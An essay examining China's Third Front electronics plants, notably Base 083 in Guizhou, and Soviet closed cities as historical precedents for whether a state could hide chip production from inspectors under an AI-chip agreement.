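# China's Third Front and Soviet closed cities as precedents for hidden electronics production

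## What the Third Front and the Soviet closed cities were

The Third Front was a Chinese industrial programme that began in 1964. The Communist government built arms works, steel mills, railways and electronics plants in the mountains of the country's interior, where it hoped they would survive an American or Soviet attack. The Soviet closed cities were towns where the state controlled entry and residence and kept the work there, and often the town itself, secret. The earliest grew up around the atomic bomb project in the late 1940s. Both systems included electronics. China built a military electronics complex, Base 083, in the mountains of Guizhou province, and from 1962 the Soviet Union concentrated its microelectronics research in Zelenograd, a restricted town near Moscow. The two cases are the closest precedents for judging whether a state has ever hidden an electronics industry and whether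 doing so would work for chips today.

Hidden electronics production matters now because of artificial intelligence. Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips, and some proposals for international agreements to limit AI would rely on counting those chips. Inspectors would need to know every plant that can make advanced chips so that they could track the output from the factory onward. If a government ran a secret plant, the count would be wrong by an unknown amount, and the other parties would have reason to doubt the whole agreement.

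### The Third Front

The historian Covell Meyskens, in *Mao's Third Front*, traces the programme to a report that the Chinese army's General Staff wrote in April 1964. The officers warned that most of the country's industry stood in fourteen large coastal cities within reach of air raids or a nuclear strike. Mao Zedong responded in May by telling his planners to divide the country into three zones. The First Front ran along the coast and the Second lay behind it. The Third, deep inland, would hold a heavy-industrial base to which the government could retreat if an invader took the rest of the country.

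Mao's colleagues were lukewarm about the programme. Deng Xiaoping and Liu Shaoqi had been drafting a five-year plan that favoured farming, consumer goods and the coast, and they remembered the Great Leap Forward, the crash industrialisation of 1958 that ended in a famine with about 30 million deaths. They came to support the programme in August 1964, after the Gulf of Tonkin incident and the American bombing of North Vietnam. Meyskens argues that Mao used the war scare to overcome their resistance, whereas several earlier historians saw broad agreement from the start. Lüthi (2020), in *Mao's Secret Factories in Cold War China*, a review of Meyskens's book, goes further, concluding that the programme served Mao's political survival more than the nation's. Historians disagree about how sincere the fear of war was, but not that it was a fear of bombing and invasion.

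Meyskens's *The Third Front Campaign* describes two waves of construction, each a response to a different foreign threat. The first began in 1964 in response to the American threat from Vietnam. It concentrated on the southwest, with three railways, a steel town at Panzhihua and a weapons complex in the mountains around Chongqing, until the Cultural Revolution disrupted it in late 1966. The second followed the 1969 border clashes between Chinese and Soviet troops and added hundreds of projects in central and northwestern China. The campaign became less urgent in 1972, when relations with the United States improved, but completing unfinished projects still took about a third of the national construction budget until the late 1970s.

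From 1964 to 1980 the Third Front absorbed nearly 40 per cent of that budget, according to Kendall and Meyskens's *Introduction* (2024), which opens a journal issue on the programme's aftermath. They estimate that four million urban workers moved inland with their families and that another 11 million rural people served as temporary builders. Meyskens's essay on the campaign gives the same total of 15 million but with only about one million from the cities, so the split between urban and rural workers is less certain than the total. The money and labour went into more than 1,000 projects, including nearly 400 existing enterprises that the state moved out of coastal cities.

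The central government required key plants to be near mountains, dispersed and hidden (*kaoshan*, *fensan*, *yinbi*). Some factories were built in caves. Meyskens (2015), in *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China*, interprets the rule as preparation for a war against technically superior enemies, and notes that the chosen areas closely resembled the party's old guerrilla bases and the stops on the Long March. Planners accepted obvious inefficiencies to follow the rule. They often routed main railway lines at a distance from large factories, which then needed extra roads and track. The No. 2 Auto Works, a flagship project, was scattered among several mountain valleys around Shiyan in Hubei.

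The rule had exceptions. The economist Barry Naughton (2024), in *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*, mentions two Third Front factories at Luzhou in Sichuan that stood on the edge of the city, roughly where planners would have put them if they had not been considering war.

Mao also told the Politburo in June 1964 that every province should have its own military industry. This led to the Small Third Front, a set of backup arms and industrial sites in the hills of the coastal and near-coastal provinces. Shandong province built electronics, steel and chemical plants in its mountainous interior and moved 16 general machinery factories there from its coastal cities, while six larger ones left the province for the main Third Front. Shanghai relocated or duplicated factories in the south of neighbouring Anhui, where they employed at least 100,000 people. Around 1970, China's hidden industry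 was therefore spread across most provinces, and some of its electronics production was a day's journey or less from the coast.

### Soviet restricted towns

The nuclear programme had the strictest closed cities. Elena Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* lists the ten where the Soviet Union designed and produced its nuclear weapons. One of the earliest was Arzamas-16, today Sarov, which the state founded in 1946 around a former monastery some 250 miles from Moscow. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) reports that barbed wire and guards surrounded the town, and nobody came or went without permission. Officials removed it from maps and its residents from the census. They distrusted typists, so scientists had to write reports by hand and use code words, such as "zero point" for a neutron. In return, the residents ate and lived better than most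 Soviet citizens.

Officials named a Soviet closed city after the nearest known town and added the number of a post office branch, a system that Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* dates to 1954. All mail for Tomsk-7, a walled city of 100,000 people, went to a single postal box, as Russian Life's *Life in a PO Box* (1996) reported when the city was still closed. To hide the residents of closed cities but keep them in the national census total, statisticians "smeared" them across the figures for the rest of the territory, in the phrase of the demographic bulletin article *Архипелаг «ЗАТО»* (1997) ("The ZATO Archipelago", from the Russian abbreviation for a closed town). A law of 1992 finally listed 47 such settlements with about 1.5 million inhabitants, ten under the atomic ministry and 37 under the Ministry of Defence. *冷戦の内部構造*, a Japanese study of the Soviet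 defence industries by 片桐 (Katagiri), distinguishes the towns that developed and made weapons from the missile and submarine bases and from the test sites.

Science towns were usually less restricted than closed cities. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Glenn Schweitzer (2000) counts 65 of them with three million people. Of these, 29 were in a belt around Moscow, each isolated according to how sensitive its experiments were. Akademgorodok in Siberia was among the more open towns, and Schweitzer and other Americans toured its laboratories in 1964. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2021) cautions in *Atomized urbanism* that closed cities and science towns overlapped, but neither group contained the other. Zelenograd was in the Moscow belt, and calling it a "closed city" does little to establish how restricted it was.

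A Soviet factory could be secret without being in a closed city. Many weapons and military electronics bureaus were "boxes", single establishments that outsiders knew only by a mailbox number, according to the Wikipedia article *Closed city*. These bureaus, and offices across the economy, had "first departments" that guarded secrets and reported to state security. Siddiqi (2023), in *The materiality of secrets*, traces these departments to a set of instructions from 1948 and finds that they mainly guarded paper. When an engineer at a rocket institute lost two copies of a report in 1954, a commission established that the report contained nothing secret. But because its cover was stamped, the ministry continued the search and extended it to at least three other institutes.

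### What a state can hide, and from whom

A government can try to hide a factory's existence, location, products or output, and may succeed with one but fail with another.

China hid the existence of the Third Front as a programme for well over a decade. The phrase first appeared in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, on 13 January 1978, in a passing mention in a story about a fire. Before that, newspapers had described some of the individual construction projects without saying what they belonged to. Once the rules relaxed, the programme took little work to piece together. In 1982, Naughton worked in a university library in Wuhan and copied every mention of the Third Front he came across onto index cards. He left China with more than a hundred cards, enough for the first serious article on the programme as a whole.

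Officials at Arzamas-16 were preoccupied with hiding its location. The town was originally called Arzamas-60 and lay 60 kilometres from the city of Arzamas, so they soon changed the number for fear that someone would work out where it was.

A site's purpose can stay hidden even when foreigners visit. On the 1964 visit to Akademgorodok, its founder, the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev, showed his American guests a water gun that shattered stacks of bricks about 60 feet away, but he did not say what it was for. Schweitzer suspected weapons research and never found out. A more ordinary case is the institute in Siddiqi's archives that designed copying machines for civilian offices and had a small unit on defence contracts. Its 1987 annual report discusses at length how an enemy might discover the defence work through intercepted correspondence, spies on the staff, or employees who emigrated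 to Israel.

Output is the easiest of the four to overlook. The Soviet state routinely classified a great deal of economic information, so a foreigner might know a plant's address and product but not how much it made. An agreement that counts chips would be as vulnerable to hidden output as to the other kinds of concealment. A declared factory that makes twice what it reports distorts the count as much as an undeclared factory that makes the reported amount.

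The two governments had at least three audiences in mind when they hid these sites: their own public, foreign intelligence services and enemy bomber crews. A bomber crew needs coordinates and a target that its bombs can destroy, but not production figures. An intelligence service wants those too. The public was told the least. In China the authorities checked recruits for foreign contacts and suspect class origins before sending them inland, and Meyskens writes that in 1978 most people could have told an inquirer nothing about the Third Front. Naughton, however, remembers that everybody knew the general story, because nearly everybody had some experience of it. Both can be right if people knew about the part they had experienced but not the program's name or full extent. A blank on a Soviet map is evidence about what Soviet citizens were allowed to know, but it doesn't show that the CIA was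 ignorant.

### Surviving an attack and evading an inspector

The Third Front's planners wanted factories that would keep working after a war had begun. The whole siting rule served that aim, as did the wider building programme. Engineers extended Beijing's first subway into the hills west of the capital, to the start of a Third Front railway, so that the leadership could leave the city in wartime. Concealment was one of several means of protection. If American analysts had found a cave factory in a photograph in 1970, the rock above it would have protected it just as well.

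A state that is cheating on an agreement fails if its factory is discovered, even if thick rock protects the factory from bombs. Spreading a plant over several valleys prevents one bomb from destroying it, but adds roads, power lines and people who know something about it, any of which could lead an inspector to the other sites. An illicit factory must also stay hidden through years of construction and for as long as it runs, whereas a wartime reserve must survive the first weeks of a war. Unlike bomber pilots, inspectors may have a treaty right to visit sites and ask for records.

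Chinese writers today defend the Third Front partly as a signal that the country would fight a long war if necessary. If that was a purpose, complete secrecy would have defeated it, because the signal had to reach the enemy. Lüthi adds that hiding factories in deep valleys is less useful against aerial surveillance and satellite-guided weapons. The Soviet system is a closer precedent for secrecy, because its 1948 workplace rules grew out of fear of spies. But neither country built its electronics plants to deceive inspectors who were counting chips, so how well those plants stayed hidden is only indirect evidence of how well a country could hide plants from such inspectors.

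### How a chip is made

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of transistors and the connections between them, formed together on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. The factory, called a fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. Workers or machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, wash away the exposed or unexposed parts, and then etch the surface beneath, add material to it or alter its electrical properties. They repeat the cycle with a new pattern each time, and every layer must line up with the ones below. In the 1960s the finest details measured ten micrometres or more, roughly a tenth of the width of a hair. On the most advanced chips today, the lines are a few tens of nanometres apart.

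A speck of dust, impure water or gas, or a slightly misaligned machine can ruin a chip. Fabs measure the result as yield, the share of chips that work. If fatal defects fall at random, averaging $D$ per square centimetre, a chip of area $A$ has a yield of about $Y = e^{-AD}$. For a chip of one square centimetre, one defect in every ten square centimetres gives a yield of 90 per cent. One defect per square centimetre gives 37 per cent, and five give less than 1 per cent. A plant can therefore have its building, staff and machines in place and still produce almost no working chips. Machine tool and rifle production tolerate dust and an irregular supply of materials far better than chip production does, but the planners of the Third Front applied much the same siting rule to all three.

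## Base 083: a military electronics complex in the Guizhou mountains

At Base 083, planners applied this siting rule to a whole military electronics complex, which they built in Guizhou, a mountainous southwestern province with almost no electronics industry of its own. Wu Xi and Qian Wei (吴 and 潜, 2021) found in *中国半导体工业技术体系的起步与成长（1949—1978）* ("The Start and Growth of China's Semiconductor Industry Technology") that the industry's yearbook has no 1965 figure for Guizhou because there was too little to record. The Fourth Ministry of Machine Building, set up in 1963 to run the electronics industry, was in charge of the base. Naughton writes that this ministry controlled nearly all of the country's scarce electronics expertise, so almost any engineer who went to Guizhou left a gap somewhere else.

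Much of the detail about the base comes from Paul Kendall, a scholar of Chinese culture who made five summer visits to Guizhou, each a month long, between 2017 and 2024. *Ordinary Life Within an Extraordinary Project* (Kendall, 2025) compares what retired workers told him with local gazetteers, 1980s newspapers and workers' published memoirs.

The headquarters was in Duyun, a small city in southern Guizhou. Around Duyun there were nine factories, a hospital, a college, research institutes, a storage depot and a communications station. Ten more factories, with their own hospital and college, were around Kaili, the capital of the neighbouring prefecture. In the mid-1970s the base took over two factories near Zunyi, in the north of the province, which brought its total to 21 factories. Builders started another plant at Kaili in the 1970s, number 4252, but it was soon merged into the nearby Long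 March Factory.

Most of the plants were remote and dispersed, as the rule required, but the Long March Factory stood close to the centre of Kaili because planners in the early 1970s sometimes interpreted the dispersal order loosely. Local managers had some say over where plants were built. According to Hu Yuehan's *三线建设初期的工厂筹建* ("Setting Up Factories in the Early Third Front"), managers at factory 4504, a Third Front plant in central China, quarrelled over the site until those with political standing overruled those with technical training and chose a more radical location. Similar quarrels may have decided some of the Guizhou sites, though that is a guess.

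An isolated factory also had to provide the services of a small town. Retirees from the Duyun plants list a shop, baths, a clinic, a kindergarten and a grain store, and workers at one plant joked that it had everything except a crematorium. The base also had its own telephone exchange, within walking distance of the centre of Duyun. City factories in Mao's China provided many of the same services, and Kendall mainly argues that the Third Front plants were ordinary Chinese work units in a difficult place. But a plant in a remote valley could not rely on a city for anything it lacked. By the 1980s, commentators in the *People's Daily* were complaining that factory managers across the country spent their time on housing, schools and even marriages when they should have been running production.

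### From order to output at Yongguang

Yongguang, code number 873, was one of the semiconductor plants near Kaili. The ministry ordered one or more established factories to take responsibility for a new plant like this, an arrangement called *baojian*. These mother factories had to supply experienced staff and machines, and they trained many of the people the new plant recruited itself.

Some of the mother factories were barely established themselves. Beijing Tube Factory, a Soviet-backed vacuum tube plant of the 1950s, had helped to found two factories in Chengdu, Guoguang and Hongguang. In late 1964 Guoguang and a factory in Nanjing received orders to set up a third factory in Chengdu, Yaguang. It was built beside Guoguang on one of the city's main industrial streets, although the central government had ordered planners to keep new Third Front projects out of Chengdu and other industrial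 centres. Within a few years of its own founding, Yaguang had to give up staff to set up Yongguang, a plant in the mountains, in partnership with Beijing Tube Factory.

The first workers reached Yongguang's site in 1966. The train from Beijing took more than two days and nights. Kaili had no railway until the 1970s, so the last stage was by road across the Miaoling mountains, on narrow and sometimes icy bends. One woman told Kendall that people in her group from Beijing burst into tears when they saw the conditions and begged their leaders to send them back.

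The site was called Goat Horn Valley because of the way it curved between the mountains. A retiree who had moved there from Beijing Tube Factory called it a "mountain valley within a mountain valley". A side road led in from the main road and forked right to the housing and left to the factory. The builders needed a road, water, electricity and level ground before anyone could install machines. A retiree from the base remembered flattening the terrain with picks. When the work overwhelmed the local construction company, an army unit came to help and the factory enlisted its own workers. The retirees said the soldiers suffered most and rarely stayed to enjoy the result.

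Yongguang was operating by 1970, about four years after the first arrivals. Most plants in the base took three to four years to start, despite orders to work quickly. Kendall attributes the delay to the difficulty of building industry from nothing in remote mountains and to the political upheavals of the early Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1969.

The plants also had to train people who had never worked in electronics. A retired worker from Yuguang, one valley away from Yongguang, recalled an early workforce of about 600. Half were local recruits, 200 came from the plant's two mother factories in Chengdu, and the rest were graduates or demobilised soldiers. Most of the local recruits had left school after the middle grades. They trained outside Guizhou, at the mother factories and the ministry's schools in Beijing, Nanjing, Tianjin and Chengdu, in some cases for three years. A recruit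 to Nanfeng, another Kaili plant, spent a year at its mother factory in Beijing.

This movement of people shows how hard it was to separate a hidden electronics plant from the known ones. Only people at a few city factories had the know-how, so either they had to move to the valleys or recruits had to go to them to learn. Either way, hundreds of people then knew about both the city factory and the hidden plant.

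### What Beijing Tube Factory gave up

Beijing Tube Factory opened a semiconductor laboratory in 1957 and made germanium diodes and transistors there. In February 1959 it became the first Chinese factory to grow a single crystal of germanium. In 1964 the Fourth Ministry decided to give it a line to make three million low-power germanium transistors a year, which 吴 and 潜 describe as the first semi-mechanised germanium transistor line of Chinese design.

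The demands of the Third Front began at almost the same time. The factory's first official task was to move about 800 workers and 300 pieces of machinery to a plant in the southwest, which Kendall does not name. The factory also sent beds, chairs and tables. The move cost about 600,000 yuan, or 750 yuan per worker, not counting the production lost in Beijing.

Its semiconductor staff moved away, some to Yongguang and others to factories in Duyun and the northwestern city of Yinchuan, along with equipment that the factory had imported from Japan. Kendall, relying here on Lu Feng's history of the company, writes that these transfers "devastated" its emerging semiconductor capacity.

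吴 and 潜 give a more favourable account, in which the new transistor line put Beijing Tube Factory ahead of every other Chinese producer and kept it there. They rely partly on a history that the factory compiled for internal use in 1985. Both accounts could be true, since a damaged plant can still lead a weak industry, but only annual output figures would show how much the transfers harmed the factory, and neither work gives them. Besides its losses to the Third Front, the factory also lost technicians to Dongguang, a specialised integrated circuit plant that the state began to set up in Beijing in 1968.

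The transfers could leave both the old and new plants short of technical skill. 吴 and 潜 write that the leading technicians of the divided enterprises could not look after both at once. Many of the new plants had no supporting industry nearby and had to manage on their own.

### How secret the base was

For secrecy, the factories of Base 083 had code numbers, workers' letters went through a post office box, and workers were not supposed to tell even their families where they worked. Museums now make the code numbers seem more remarkable than they were, since factories in well-known industrial districts had them too. Among these were Beijing Tube Factory, which was number 774, and its two offshoots in Chengdu, 773 and 776.

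Some retirees told Kendall that these precautions achieved little. One worker said that the factories' locations and products soon became common knowledge, and that a report about an electronics base in Guizhou appeared in Japan while his own factory was still being built. If he was right, and his factory kept to the usual schedule, foreigners had heard of the base by about 1970.

The claim that people in the area soon knew about the factories is easier to believe than the other half of this recollection, because so many of them had dealings with the base. Local recruits made up half of Yuguang's early workforce, and some of the first workers lodged in village houses. Third Front managers negotiated with peasants over land, sometimes at length, and workers shopped at the local markets on their day off. When the base needed a local supply of small parts, it helped turn the prefecture's cork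 factory into a maker of standard fasteners. These contacts would have spread the news even if every employee had obeyed the rules.

Kendall heard of the Japanese report from one worker, roughly half a century after the event, and gives no title, date or publisher. The worker is unlikely to have read it himself, so he was probably repeating what someone had told him at the time or later. Without the original, nobody can tell whether it named Kaili and Duyun or only mentioned a rumour about Guizhou. It is worth looking for in Japanese newspapers and trade journals of the late 1960s, but until someone finds it, it should not count as proof that the base was known abroad.

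Kendall found formal interviews with the retirees very difficult to arrange and relied mainly on everyday conversation. He thought the recorded interviews used in other oral histories of the Third Front encouraged people to repeat the phrases of official commemoration. Casual talk produced less heroic and probably more honest memories, but he could not easily check them, and they came mostly from people who belonged to the few factories that survived. Many of these people liked to play down the whole enterprise, and one told him repeatedly that there was little point in studying it.

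Other people remembered the secrecy as real. In 2015 a descendant of Base 083 workers joked to Kendall that the police would have pursued Kendall if he had asked the same questions in the 1970s. In Kaili an acquaintance warned him that the retirees might take him for a spy. These accounts are compatible with that of the worker who thought the secrecy superficial, because people can be afraid to talk about something that all their neighbours know. They suggest that the rules did more to stop people from discussing the base with outsiders than to stop them from knowing about it.

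The retirees Kendall met considered the products the most secret thing about the factories. A neighbour could see a factory gate and guess from the workers' talk that the plant made electronics, but he would not know from this which components the army was buying or how many.

An analyst abroad could have started with the mother factories. Chinese publications openly described Beijing Tube Factory in 1959, and the Joint Publications Research Service, an American government agency, translated the articles in *The Peiping Electronic Tube Factory and the Mukden Aluminum-Magnesium Design Institute*. An analyst who kept following the factory might have noticed that hundreds of its workers had left, but not necessarily learned where they had gone.

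The secrecy around the plants largely lapsed in the 1980s. In 1988 the *Guizhou Daily* printed the address and telephone number of one Base 083 factory in an article promoting its products. In 1985 the *People's Daily* had described the location, history and products of another, Hualian, without using the words "Third Front". Kendall attributes the omission to the programme being, by then, more an embarrassment than a secret. The province has since come to take pride in it. In January 2026 China Daily's *Guizhou's untold story of Third Front Construction* invited readers to watch an official video about the bases.

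### What the plants made, and how much

The base mainly made components, the small parts that other factories assembled into radios, radars and missiles. 吴 and 潜 list Fengguang, in Duyun, among the semiconductor device plants the ministry built in remote areas. Yongguang took over semiconductor staff from Beijing. In the 1980s, when newspapers began to cover the factories, Hualian was making the internal parts of tape recorders, and Qunying, which made radio equipment, won provincial awards for four products.

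It is less clear whether the base made integrated circuits in Mao's time. The Chinese term for a semiconductor device covers both single transistors and complete chips, which are much harder to make. To make a simple germanium alloy transistor, workers melted a bead of metal onto each side of a thin slice of germanium. They did not have to line up each pattern with an earlier one, as chipmakers did, and a speck of dust spoiled only one transistor rather than a whole circuit. A poorly supplied mountain plant could therefore make usable transistors and still be far from making chips.

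吴 and 潜 argue that single transistors suited military equipment better than the integrated circuits of the period, because the equipment needed stable, reliable components above all and the circuits worked well only in suitable indoor conditions. Western chip makers earned large profits from telephones, televisions and computers and spent them on the next generation of circuits. A military base in Guizhou had no such market, and its main customer, the army, had little reason to press it for chips.

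Neither Kendall nor 吴 and 潜 give a production figure for any Base 083 plant, so the base's output has to be judged from the condition of the industry around it. 吴 and 潜 report that electronics plants relocated to remote mountains made poor products with many rejects. The planners had cut the plants off from their old suppliers, so they had to form hasty partnerships with whatever factories were nearby. The cork factory in Kaili that switched to fasteners is one example, but fasteners are much easier to improvise than pure gases or silicon.

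The accounts of the centrally run electronics enterprises support this. The money they had tied up in materials, unfinished goods and stock took 248 days to come back as sales in 1965, 712 days in 1968 and 700 days in 1973. When this takes nearly two years, a firm is usually waiting for parts, making things that fail or piling up goods that nobody collects. The averages cover city factories as well as remote ones, and the Cultural Revolution was at its most disruptive around 1968, so the mountain locations cannot explain all of the delay. But the figure had scarcely improved by 1973, when the worst of the turmoil was over, which suggests a more lasting cause.

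Naughton writes that many Third Front plants produced nothing, and many others made tiny batches that workers more or less assembled by hand. He says only that the Guizhou complex "ran into immense obstacles". It did better than the plants that produced nothing, since several of its factories advertised products in the 1980s and some are still in business. The yearbook has a figure for electronics in Guizhou for 1970 but none for 1965.

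The one comparison available for integrated circuits covers the whole country. In 1977 the semiconductor physicist Wang Shouwu told a meeting chaired by Deng Xiaoping that China had more than 600 semiconductor factories, which together made less than a tenth as many integrated circuits in a year as one Japanese factory with 2,000 workers made in a month. By his figures, even if Base 083 had made every chip in China, the Japanese factory would have outproduced it by more than 120 to one.

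### The move to Guiyang and Shenzhen

In the 1980s military orders shrank, and the educated staff, who had been the hardest to bring to Guizhou, began to leave. A retiree whom Kendall calls Old Liu recalled that the intellectuals in his factory had come willingly, found the conditions harsh, and used their connections to return to the cities once the rules relaxed. Local recruits like him lacked the qualifications to follow, so the factories were left with the workers who had the least formal training.

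Some managers looked for civilian work. Hualian adopted imported technology for its tape recorders. Yuguang, which two electronics plants in Chengdu had created, joined the Kaili Glass Factory to set up a glass bottle plant. Living conditions were fairly good for a while, because managers had more control over their budgets and spent some of the money on amenities. The restructuring of the 1990s was much harsher. Most of the factories went bankrupt, and by the early 2010s only one Third Front plant was still running in Kaili. The Long March Factory, near the city centre, failed around the turn of the century, and roads and housing now cover most of its land.

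In the early 1990s the base, by then called the China Zhenhua Electronics Corporation, moved some of its plants to Guiyang, the provincial capital. It built six factories and a housing estate on the city's outskirts and moved its headquarters there too. A seventh plant, Fengguang, moved only partially. The state was also moving many other Third Front factories out of the mountains across the interior.

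Some of the Guizhou factories had already expanded to Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong. In 1980 the government opened a special economic zone there, where enterprises could deal with foreign companies more freely than elsewhere in China. The factories almost immediately set up "windows", outposts for selling their goods and acquiring foreign technology, and substantial operations followed. Naughton argues that some Third Front enterprises moved to become better military producers, not to leave military work, because importing technology was far easier in Shenzhen than in Guizhou. The remoteness that protected the factories from attack had also kept them away from the suppliers and knowledge they needed.

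*SZ8X80107//The_Myriad_Transformations//Cut and Pastiche*, an essay on Shenzhen Noted, a blog about the city's history, describes how Zhenhua came to Shenzhen. The group comprised more than twenty companies from the Guizhou base and raised 10 million yuan to invest in the special economic zone. It joined the Shangbu industrial area, now known as Huaqiangbei. It needed Beijing's support, partly because Shenzhen was on the coast and open to attack, the same concern that had led to the factories being built inland.

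Jiang Zemin, who later led the country, provided some of that support as minister of electronics. According to the blog, he approved the company and its Shenzhen outpost in 1986, but he had left the ministry in 1985, so either the year or his role must be wrong. In 1991 he wrote a couplet praising the company, and characters from his calligraphy still mark the entrance to its Shenzhen compound.

Naughton credits the Guizhou firms with starting electronics production in Shenzhen. But according to the blog, Huaqiang, a company the authorities formed in 1979 from three small Third Front factories in northern Guangdong, began building the Shangbu area before Zhenhua joined it. In both accounts, factories that the state had once hidden in the hills helped found what became one of the world's most open and best-connected electronics centres.

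By the mid-1980s the Fourth Ministry had become the Ministry of Electronics Industry, and the CIA's *The Management of China's Electronics Industry* described it bureau by bureau, including the one responsible for vacuum tubes, semiconductor devices and integrated circuits. In 1989 the state regrouped the ministry's firms as the China Electronics Corporation. The corporation took over Zhenhua in 2010 and moved its headquarters to Shenzhen in December 2021.

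Zhenhua is still based in Guiyang. It sells many civilian goods, but Naughton has no doubt that its core mission is to supply electronics to the armed forces and the space programme. It also has a company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, so investors now study work that employees were once ordered not to mention. In 2019 a Chinese stockbroker's report on the listed company traced it back to Base 083 and named seven subsidiaries that made its electronic components, including Yongguang, Qunying and Hualian.

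## Other Third Front chip plants, and what the programme cost

Base 083 mainly made components. The Third Front's work on integrated circuits is easier to trace at three other places: Yongchuan, a county west of Chongqing; the Xi'an area in Shaanxi; and Qin'an, a county in the hills of Gansu. All three projects began between 1965 and 1969 and have successors that still work on chips.

### Yongchuan, Xi'an and Qin'an

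In 1968 the state founded the Sichuan Institute of Solid-State Circuits, now the 24th Institute, at Yongchuan. 吴 and 潜 call it the first institute in China planned specifically for integrated circuits. Two sister institutes from the same army research academy also settled in the town. 张 (Zhang Yizhu, 2023), a reporter for Chongqing Daily, quotes a specialist at the institutes' successor company who credits the 24th Institute with China's first large-scale integrated circuit, a chip with roughly a thousand components or more. The specialist gives no date and has an interest in the claim.

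The institute's other work makes the claim plausible. After the Cultural Revolution, it helped develop circuits for a four-bit microprocessor, a small microcomputer and a memory chip that stored about 4,000 bits. A memory chip of that size needs at least one transistor per bit, so the institute did reach large-scale integration, whether or not it was the first to do so.

But the Sichuan institute was a laboratory, and when the government wanted to produce chips in volume it turned to Beijing. In 1976 it put 49 million yuan into the Dongguang plant there, for 5,000 square metres of clean workshops and a production line assembled from separately imported machines. Engineers from the Sichuan institute helped to build both. The state had placed their expertise in the interior for safety, but was now using it for a factory in the most obvious target in the country. The institute moved from Yongchuan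 to Nanping, in the city of Chongqing, in 1993. Since 2022 it has belonged to a larger chip research institute whose designs include chips for cars.

The Xi'an institute grew out of the missile programme. Lee and Boyle (2020), in *Chinese Nuclear Missile Guidance Systems*, trace it to 1965, when a special committee of the party leadership ordered the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop a guidance computer for long-range missiles. Project 156, as it was called, drew on six of the academy's institutes. The office in charge later became the Lishan Microelectronics Institute and then the Xi'an Institute of Microelectronics Technology, or 771 Institute, which has no connection with factory 771 in Guizhou. The institute built the computer that steered the Long March 2 rocket and the onboard computer of the DF-5 intercontinental missile, which the army deployed in the early 1980s.

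The 771 Institute is the best evidence that the interior could produce chips that mattered, but it made them in small batches for a customer who would pay almost anything. Each missile carries very few computers, so an institute that supplies a small missile force can throw away most of its chips and still meet its orders. When military orders shrank, the institute spun off ZTE, now a large telecommunications company, whose founder had been one of its engineers. By 2020 the institute had about 5,000 employees and two production lines for military chips, with a reported capacity of 20,000 small wafers a month. Its finest process was 0.35 micrometres, when TSMC in Taiwan was mass-producing chips of the 5-nanometre generation. Lee and Boyle regard this as a possible weakness in China's missile supply chain.

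According to Wikiwand's *Huatian Technology*, the state set up Yonghong, factory number 749, in Qin'an in 1969 to produce integrated circuits. 吴 and 潜 mention a second plant in the Tianshui area, Tianguang, which the Fourth Ministry converted from making single transistors to making chips. Hu Yuehan, citing the historian Duan Wei, notes that the Third Front plants around Tianshui, in Gansu, did not strictly follow the siting rule calling for mountains, caves and concealment, and that officials chose the sites after several rounds of study.

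Yonghong moved from Qin'an to the city of Tianshui in 1994 and became Huatian Technology, which had more than 26,000 employees in 2023. Huatian seals and tests chips made by other companies. This work tolerates far more dust than making wafers does, so the firm's success is little evidence of how well the original factory made chips.

None of these accounts gives an output figure for the Mao years, so the best measure is still Wang Shouwu's comparison of the whole country's output with that of one Japanese factory.

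### How Factory 4504 came to its hillside

State Factory 4504, in the hills of western Hubei, was meant to supply specialised machinery to the electronics industry. Its first product was a machine tool that cuts with a thin wire. The factory did not make chips, but Hu's study of it shows in unusual detail how people chose a site for a Third Front electronics plant. Hu used minutes of the meetings at the factory's construction headquarters from 1969 to 1971, as well as interviews with former staff.

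In August 1964 the State Construction Commission told planners to disperse plants widely, in small clusters. Only "a few" of the most advanced defence projects had to follow the full siting rule. The commission did not specify which ones, so each ministry, province and factory could interpret the rule for itself. At Hongquan, a Third Front plant in the southwest, the managers gave up a site among ravines and cliffs and built on flatter ground nearby.

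At 4504, the army's representatives and the political officers wanted the whole factory up in the hills. The engineers and production managers accepted dispersal but wanted to be near a road junction or a market town. The head of construction told provincial and army officials that 4504 was a plant of only ordinary secrecy and would do better close to a railway or a road. The military district's chief of staff replied that railways and roads were military targets and that the head of construction had no idea of war readiness. The head of construction had to make a formal self-criticism.

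The team first considered a site in Yichang, on the Yangtze, but the ground was steep and most freight came by water, which was awkward for a plant that needed iron, coal and large amounts of sand. A flat site near Yicheng was next to a big electrical substation, which an enemy would bomb. Another, in Nanzhang county, had a cave with open ground in front of it, but also a reservoir, and the team feared that American aircraft would burst the dam. They thus rejected two sites because of nearby power or water infrastructure that a factory would normally need. They settled on a hill 15 kilometres from the Nanzhang county seat. In Hu's account, the planners thought about bombing throughout the search, but nobody worried that a foreign analyst might discover what the factory made.

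The regional army commander also forbade the factory to take farmland and told its managers that anyone who did so was no better than a landlord. Workers therefore blasted terraces out of the hillside, and the rubble filled ponds that the farmers had used for irrigation. The managers argued over whether to build one canteen or two, and chose two on different sites for war readiness.

Many of the problems at Factory 4504 had little to do with its hill site. In early 1970, before any workshops had been built, its leaders decided to produce the first machine by the May holiday. Foundry workers broke up lumps of sand by hand and melted iron outdoors. Others shaped a key part with sledgehammers, because a neighbouring factory with a steam hammer could not start the job for more than ten days. Recruits from Wuhan spent six months hauling bricks and mixing concrete before being taught a trade. The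 ministry then ordered 200 machines for 1971, and the managers, who had no milling machines, discussed offering to make 100 or 150. The factory was finished in 1972, moved to the city of Xiangyang in the early reform years and went bankrupt in 2005.

### The same troubles in the cities

The big cities had roads, power and universities, and their chip industry did badly too. China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, which Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* puts seven years after the United States. By the end of that year, Chinese factories were making more semiconductor devices than vacuum tubes. 吴 and 潜 argue that China switched from tubes to transistors at almost the same time as the West, then fell behind in moving from transistors to chips. The government had concentrated chip production in Beijing and Shanghai, and two plants there, Dongguang and Shanghai Radio Factory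 No. 19, dominated production in their best years. Wang's dismal comparison includes both plants.

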